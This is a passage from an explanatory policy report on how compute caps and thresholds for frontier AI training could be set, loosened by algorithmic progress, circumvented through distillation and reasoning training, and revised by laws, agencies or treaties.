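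Some improvements in algorithms weaken a hardware cap but not an operations cap. A method that only makes the same calculation run faster raises utilisation, so a developer can do more with the same hardware. The number of operations stays the same, so the method doesn't let the developer do more under an operations cap.

Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable, and Barnett leaves their value to future work. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer contributed more than all the other improvements they considered combined. Its inventors used a single machine with eight P100 chips, and one H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat their experiments in about 28 hours. A cap that ruled out half of the innovations in the catalogue would still have allowed the Transformer.

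Scale may matter more for choosing which ideas to keep than for coming up with them. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that an important method may look unimpressive in a small test. A cap would make both mistakes more common, even if it didn't stop anyone from having ideas.

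Innovations are also taking more compute to develop. Excluding innovations that took a negligible number of operations, the compute used in the experiments grew 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at these levels might then slow algorithmic progress.

The first figure equals MIRI's proposed limit, but that limit applies to each training run, so researchers could still use 10^24 FLOP across a series of smaller experiments. The second equals the level at which Aguirre would require extra verification but not prohibit training.

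The projection also shows what researchers with plenty of compute would probably use, which may be far more than they need. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones earlier, and perhaps look for methods that suit small systems. For this reason, Barnett expects his count to overstate the effect of caps.

Other limitations have the opposite effect. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts, most later tests at larger scale, and the earlier work each paper builds on. He also had no access to innovations that companies keep secret, and he did not study post-training. Some papers gave too little information for an estimate, and developers tend to cite their own work. For example, five of the 17 innovations he found for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. "About half" is therefore a rough historical count and a poor basis for predicting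 how much a particular cap would slow research. Barnett advises combining caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

### Ability that a training count misses

Distillation shifts part of the compute needed to produce a model into training another model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the ability of the original, BERT, with 3% of its compute. Under a rule that doesn't count the compute used to train BERT, that is a 33-fold reduction. Ordinary algorithmic progress at threefold a year would take more than three years to achieve the same reduction.

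But a developer can only use distillation to approach the ability of a model that already exists. Ho notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation does not give access to abilities beyond that level. Distillation can therefore get around a cap only up to the ability of the best model anyone trained before the cap or in breach of it. Some operations caps would close this loophole and others would not, because laws and proposals differ on whether to count the original model's training compute. A hardware cap does little to close it, because the new training run is small.

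Reinforcement learning is a different problem, because an operations cap can count the computation it uses without measuring how much ability it adds. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, though longer reasoning at run time also contributed to the gains. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training.

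A drafter can leave room for such gains, but has to guess how large they will be. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. They suggested regulators could add a roughly tenfold buffer for future improvements in post-training. Ho and a co-author later estimated that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics tests, which would have used up the whole buffer.

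A trained model can do better still if it reasons for longer, makes many attempts at a problem, or has tools such as a web browser and a place to run code. None of this adds to the training count. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that uses more computation at run time, though he offers no measurement for this. If he is right, the training needed for that ability could fall from 100 times MIRI's limit to the limit itself.

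A hardware cap has an advantage here, because developers need chips to run models as well as to train them. But in *The Closing Window*, Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. A hardware cap therefore limits how many copies an owner can run and how long they can reason, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the model. Barnett expects that if a dangerous task required a lot of computation at run time, only large clusters could do it, and those would already be monitored under a treaty.

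Computation at run time also complicates a capability cap. Suppose inspectors let a model reason for an hour on each task and find that it stays under the cap. A customer who lets it reason for a week with better tools may get results the inspectors never saw. The cap remains meaningful only if the rule specifies the time and tools for the test, and these at least match what users will have.

### Compute as a failing proxy

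Some critics conclude that training compute is a poor basis for regulation. Cohere's primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the case made by Sara Hooker, who led the company's research lab. She argues that training compute does not determine what a model can do, and that its capabilities do not determine how much harm it causes. Harm also depends on the training data, the safety measures and the setting in which people use the model. The primer warns that developers may respond to a threshold by manipulating the compute count instead of reducing the risk.

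For the first step, Cohere cites smaller models that outperform larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, does better than BLOOM, with 176 billion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because parameter count is only one part of training compute and Aya 23 is a newer model that benefited from better methods. Such comparisons show that reaching a given level of ability takes less compute over time, but not that a developer could cut its compute today without losing ability. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds by arguing that, with a given set of algorithms, a model trained with less compute is generally less capable.

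Epoch AI makes a stronger objection, that the training process itself is changing. Updating the threshold from time to time would be enough if only pre-training algorithms were improving. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of training compute. Developers now combine it with distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, and nobody knows how much ability each contributes per operation. Epoch AI warns that regulators may eventually be unable to use training compute even to identify the most advanced models. Ansari believes that training compute no longer determines ability at the frontier.

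Yet the two sides disagree less than this suggests. Ansari still considers thresholds a useful first screen, and Epoch AI expects that new abilities will probably keep appearing in the models with the most compute. Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter. They accept that it may miss some dangerous models and flag some harmless ones, as long as tests and other laws deal with these errors.

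This defence does not apply well to a ban. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final the requirements should be. They accept precautions based on compute alone if a developer can drop them once tests show that the model is safe, but a ban leaves no model to test. They also argue that stricter requirements need a higher threshold, so that they affect fewer developers. By that reasoning, a ban at 10^27 FLOP is easier to justify than one at 10^24. But raising the limit a thousandfold also cuts the safety margin by a factor of a thousand, which algorithmic progress at the threefold rate would take more than six years to do.

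A ban would also make compute a worse proxy for danger. Leading developers keep increasing their training compute under a reporting threshold, so the compute count still identifies their models. A ban would give them all reason to train just below the limit. Their models would then have nearly the same count and differ mainly in data, distillation, reinforcement learning and run-time methods, which the count measures poorly. The regulator would have to test the models to find the dangerous ones.

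The better argument for a ban is that it slows everyone down, whether or not compute can identify the dangerous models. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year. Together with threefold algorithmic progress, this makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year, or tenfold about every 10 months. With an operations cap at the current frontier, effective compute would grow only threefold a year, and a tenfold increase would take about 25 months. If Ho's guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year is right, a tenfold increase would take 12 months with the cap and seven without it. Under either estimate, progress with the cap would be slower still if, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, many past efficiency gains depended on growing compute.

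## Setting the number and revising it

A drafter can consider four things when setting a cap: the compute used to train existing models, a guess at how much compute is dangerous, a safety margin between that guess and the cap, and the lawful work the cap would stop. The European threshold is based mostly on the compute used for existing models. Erben and colleagues think lawmakers probably chose 10^25 FLOP to cover models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting.

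A ban has to start instead from the amount of compute that would be dangerous. Suppose a drafter thinks a run of 10^27 FLOP would be dangerous and sets the cap at 10^26, a margin of 10. If the treaty copies the Commission's 30% tolerance for reported totals, a run can use 1.3 times the cap. If governments need a year to lower the cap, algorithmic progress at the usual estimate uses up another factor of 3. That leaves a margin of 10 ÷ (1.3 × 3) ≈ 2.6 for error about where the danger begins, and nobody can estimate that to within a factor of 2.6.

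### MIRI's reasoning for 10^24 and 10^22

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the lowest of the proposed bans. The draft agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval in advance, and the governing body could pause those runs. People could keep using older models of any size, but could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If post-training was 20% of that, the limit would be an eighth of what R1's post-training used. The agreement is also open to exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

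MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. But it concedes that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws don't settle this, because they predict loss rather than useful ability, and only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore cannot calculate a safety margin, and its two numbers are bets:

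- 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts.
- 10^22 FLOP is too little even with methods that someone develops illegally afterwards.

The second bet depends on inspectors, who would check each monitored run against a list of methods that predate the agreement. A developer could then use a newer method only in runs below 10^22 FLOP or on hidden chips.

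MIRI sets the numbers low because it thinks current frontier models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons. It compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. A training run at the limit would cost about $1 million.

The delay before a treaty takes effect is another reason to set a low cap. MIRI imagines a delay of one to two years. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at today's efficiency. A new model trained within the cap could therefore be about as good as R1 as soon as the treaty takes effect.

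Higher limits are easier to monitor, but MIRI gave this less weight. It says that 16 H100s, the most an owner could keep unregistered, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and that inspectors might notice such a long run. The 730-day figure assumes the chips run at peak speed throughout, and a real run would take more like five years.

On the forum LessWrong, where MIRI also published its reasoning, a commenter who supported the proposal warned that policymakers might dismiss a ban so far below the European and Californian thresholds. The commenter thought lawmakers had based those thresholds on political feasibility rather than safety analysis. Someone from MIRI's side replied in agreement. The comparison is not quite fair to MIRI, because those laws only impose duties and nobody chose their thresholds as safe limits. Still, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would stop projects that the laws do not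 yet treat as advanced, and MIRI would have to persuade governments that the danger justifies this.

Another commenter thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. One H100 can perform that many operations in just over a day at peak speed, and the commenter argued that governments should not rely on a plan that requires them to enforce such a limit. This objection is harder to answer because any limit that governments can enforce leaves some chance that the danger begins below it. Lowering the limit reduces that chance, but only while inspectors can still enforce it.

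### Why bans and reporting thresholds move apart

As algorithms improve, training a dangerous model takes less compute, so a ban's compute limit has to fall to keep the same margin of safety. A reporting threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise, because the leading developers keep using more compute.

Suppose a ban and a reporting requirement both start with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The ban threshold falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve, and the reporting threshold rises by a factor of five each year as frontier training compute grows. After three years, the ban threshold is 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP and the reporting threshold is 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 3,000 times higher.

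A reporting threshold also has to fall if the regulator wants reports on every model with a certain ability, and Erben and colleagues ask policymakers to decide which aim they have. They give two other reasons for raising a threshold, which are that society may learn to cope with abilities that were once risky and that regulators can assess only so many models. Only the first could also justify raising a ban's threshold, because a shortage of assessors does not make a model safer. MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP supports its ban, so it would have to fall when the ban's threshold does.

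Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass each threshold. They assumed that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year and that 40% of it goes to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

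| Threshold | Median, end of 2026 | Median, end of 2028 | 90% range, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 | 27 | 9–56 |

These are running totals that include old models. By contrast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% ranges that together span 6 to 35.

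Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts always fell within the 90% ranges. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. Their data also cover only notable models, which probably makes the medians too low. On the other hand, the European AI Act will not apply to all of the models, because some will never be on sale in Europe. An earlier forecast by Erben and colleagues shows how uncertain such counts are. For dates between August 2025 and August 2026, its range for models above 10^25 FLOP ran from 25 to 2,007.

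Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 covers previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. The forecast suggests the threshold would soon need to rise again. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives roughly 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and 34 in 2028. Covering only 17 new models in 2028 would require a threshold of 10^27 FLOP.

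By the same forecast, a ban that began in 2027 would prevent about 88 models by the end of 2028 if the limit was 10^25 FLOP, but about 25 if it was 10^27. Most of the 88 would presumably be harmless, since companies had already released dozens of models of that size.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far does not work as a ban. If the limit is a tenth of the largest run, no later run can surpass that run, so the limit stays fixed while algorithms improve. Setting the limit at a fixed multiple above the largest run lets each new record raise it.

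### How long a margin of 10 lasts

An operations cap with a tenfold safety margin lasts about 2.1 years if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, and about seven months if they become 60 times as efficient each year, the highest published estimate.

A cap on spending also loosens as hardware gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, the two gains multiply to 3.9 or 78 times a year.

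| Algorithmic gain per year | Operations cap | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

The 1.3 is a cautious assumption. Epoch AI measured 1.49 for recent chips, and with that figure the spending cap lasts about 1.5 years in the first row. In the second row, using 1.49 instead of 1.3 makes almost no difference, because algorithms account for nearly all of the change.

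A drafter can also solve the margin formula for the margin needed to last until the next revision. If the allowed ability grows by a factor g each year and revisions come every r years, the margin must be at least g^r. For an operations cap that governments revise every two years, the minimum margin is 9 at the slower rate and 3,600 at the faster one. With revisions every six months, it falls to 1.7 and 7.7. Frequent revision therefore allows a much smaller margin, provided that the revisions happen.

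### Who can change the number, and how fast

**EU delegated acts.** The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. The Commission can make the change by delegated act, without a new law. It must first consult experts from each member state (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 97*). The change then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three (*Article 97 exercise of the delegation*).

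The last stage therefore takes at most six months, but the Commission first has to decide to act. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the text of July 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had not committed to updating it, though experts and EU governments had called for it to do so. By then the number was based on technology two and a half years old. A ban with a margin of 10 would have run out in that time, even at the slower rate.

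A ban would also need a different test from the AI Act's, which is "the state of the art". That test suits a threshold meant to follow the leading models, but it would raise a ban's compute limit as those models advanced.

**Ordinary legislation.** The EU's first substantive amendment to its AI Act shows how fast a legislature can move. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. It took effect on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But legislators had a deadline, because the amendment postponed duties for high-risk systems that would have begun on 2 August. Many companies also wanted this change, whereas many would oppose a proposal to tighten a ban.

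California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Changing the compute threshold therefore takes both an annual report and a bill. An agency that can change the threshold itself is faster. Kumar and Manning note that the Bureau of Industry and Security had this power under the AI Diffusion Rule, which used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify models subject to controls.

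Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on the number of models covered, recent gains in capability, and evidence on algorithmic efficiency. Elsewhere in the study, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react to a sudden breakthrough. This would give developers less certainty, because a training run takes two to six months and the threshold might change before it finishes. Erben and colleagues propose publishing expected ranges in advance. A ban would also need a rule for runs that were lawful when they started but no longer are.

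**Scheduled changes.** A law or treaty could lower the cap automatically, for instance by dividing it by 3 every year. Nobody would have to agree on each reduction, but the rate might be wrong. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, the cap still loosens 20-fold a year, and a tenfold margin lasts about nine months. If they improve only 1.6-fold, the cap needlessly becomes almost twice as strict each year.

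A threshold that falls on a schedule also eventually reaches ordinary computing. If a ban's threshold started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold a year, it would reach 10^22 in a little over four years. MIRI chose 10^22 for monitoring so that hobbyists and ordinary users would not break the rules by accident. After another four years, the ban would apply at 10^20 FLOP, which the commenter considered impractical to enforce.

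**Indexing.** A reporting threshold can follow the size of the largest known training run, though Erben and colleagues warn that leading developers could influence it by choosing what to disclose. A ban would have to follow algorithmic efficiency, which is much harder to measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring it with a broad set of capability tests. If the first model to reach a certain score took 10^25 FLOP and a later model reaches it with 2.5 × 10^24, the regulator would divide the cap by 4.

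With this method, regulators don't have to test for every possible danger, because the tests only measure how far compute requirements have fallen. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a substantial safety margin to allow for imprecise tests, and they leave open which tests to use. Regulators would also lower the cap late, since someone has to train the more efficient model before they can measure it. Developers who know that a good result will lower the cap have a reason to hide it. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could fund their own experiments on algorithmic efficiency, though they consider experiments at frontier scale prohibitively expensive.

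Amending a treaty's cap can be slow, especially if the new number takes effect only once every state has ratified it. The Wassenaar group's limit for supercomputers, for example, fell far behind the American one. Some treaties allow faster changes. Under the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, the parties can tighten existing limits by a qualified majority, and the change binds everyone after about six months. MIRI's draft allows the thresholds to change as needed.

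The default when the parties cannot agree may matter more than the voting rule. Under an ordinary treaty, the old number stays in force during a deadlock, so the ban loosens as algorithms improve. If the treaty instead schedules reductions and requires a vote to stop them, the reductions continue through a deadlock and tighten the ban.

| Means of revision | Time needed | Within 2.1 years? | Within 7 months? |
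|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | 3 to 6 months after the Commission acts | yes, if it acts | only if a draft is ready |
| Ordinary legislation | 8 months in a fast case | yes | no |
| Annual agency advice, then a bill | a year or more | probably | no |
| Twice-yearly review by an agency with power to act | about 6 months | yes | barely |
| Scheduled reductions | none | yes | yes, but perhaps by too little |
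| Indexing to efficiency | as long as the tests take | yes | possibly |
| Amendment that every state ratifies | likely years | doubtful | no |

At a threefold gain, most of these can keep up if officials start early. At 60-fold, only automatic changes and an agency with direct power have a chance, and they would have to lower a cap that started at 10^24 FLOP to 10^20 FLOP in just over two years.

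### Adding a hardware cap

Since revision has these limits, a drafter may try to slow the progress that makes it necessary, for example by combining an operations cap with limits on hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues want chips that enforce a ceiling on operations, a registry that tracks chips and their users, and controls on exports and production. They argue that the system is liable to collapse if any of these is missing, but acknowledge that some parts, particularly the changes to chips, are not ready.

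A hardware cap does not directly extend the life of an operations cap, because a developer has to obey whichever limit is stricter, and better algorithms allow more capable models under either. The hardware cap does add protection against secret runs and against heavy use of computation after training.

It could extend the cap's life indirectly by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments. If the algorithmic gain fell from threefold to twofold a year, a margin of 10 would last 3.3 years instead of 2.1. At the 1.5-fold gain that Rahman assumes under a strict treaty, it would last 5.7 years. But Barnett's catalogue of past innovations suggests that hardware limits alone would have to be very strict to slow algorithmic progress. Researchers developed about half of the innovations in it with less computing capacity than eight H100s.

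### Restricting the research

MIRI's agreement would therefore also restrict research that advances frontier AI, and its fixed cap depends on that restriction. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such restrictions, but not which research they should forbid. It lists 28 measures: eight against secret projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five for monitored chips, and three to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

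He rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work highest as safeguards against secret projects. An American programme that pays securities-fraud informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected could serve as a model. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to watch the most important ones. For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks of their code and of what they ask AI models to do, with people stepping in only when a check finds something.

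Another of his measures directly protects the number in an operations cap. Inspectors would review the code of training runs on monitored clusters and reject any that used new methods. A secret laboratory might then discover a better algorithm on a few chips but be unable to use it in a large run. Inspectors could also test new models. If models improve despite the limits on compute and research, someone may be breaking the rules, or the rules may have a gap.

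Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in the same proportion, a threefold gain would take at least ten years instead of one, and a margin of 10 would last at least 21 years. That is optimistic, because the remaining effort might come from the most determined and best-funded groups, including states.

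Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Eight H100s are enough for much useful research, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. For now, a secret project also needs rare experts, who may reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, such a project will need only computers and a copy of a capable model, so a research ban would work best if it began before then.

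The ban on research would also be the most intrusive part of the agreement. It can make an idea or a publication illegal, whereas a limit on chips affects people who own a lot of hardware. Scher acknowledges that a government could use its enforcement powers to suppress legitimate research or watch political opponents, and is uncertain how easily states could verify compliance with the ban.

### Duties for large companies

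*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes relying less on thresholds for models and regulating companies according to their annual spending. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as companies, partly because risky products in those industries change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten firms in the United States that build frontier systems.

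Some people object to thresholds for models partly because powerful systems now combine several models with other software. One such threshold was in SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024 that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Critics pointed out that the bill would cover far more than the leading models as compute became cheaper. Legislators responded by limiting it to models that cost at least $100 million to train.

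That amendment makes sense for a rule that imposes duties, because it keeps cheaper models out of scope without anyone revising the number. It would be a mistake in a ban, because as prices fall, more runs above 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million and become lawful, and better algorithms would make each of them more capable.

Duties on companies would not stop a ban from loosening, and they would miss a small firm that used better algorithms to train a dangerous model cheaply. They would mainly help a regulator set the cap by providing information. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that, for now, regulation should mainly help policymakers and the public understand the risks, and their proposal also covers how companies handle secret algorithms. A regulator with access to those algorithms could measure how much compute the newest methods save and lower the cap before they spread to other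 developers, rather than waiting to infer the savings from models already on sale.
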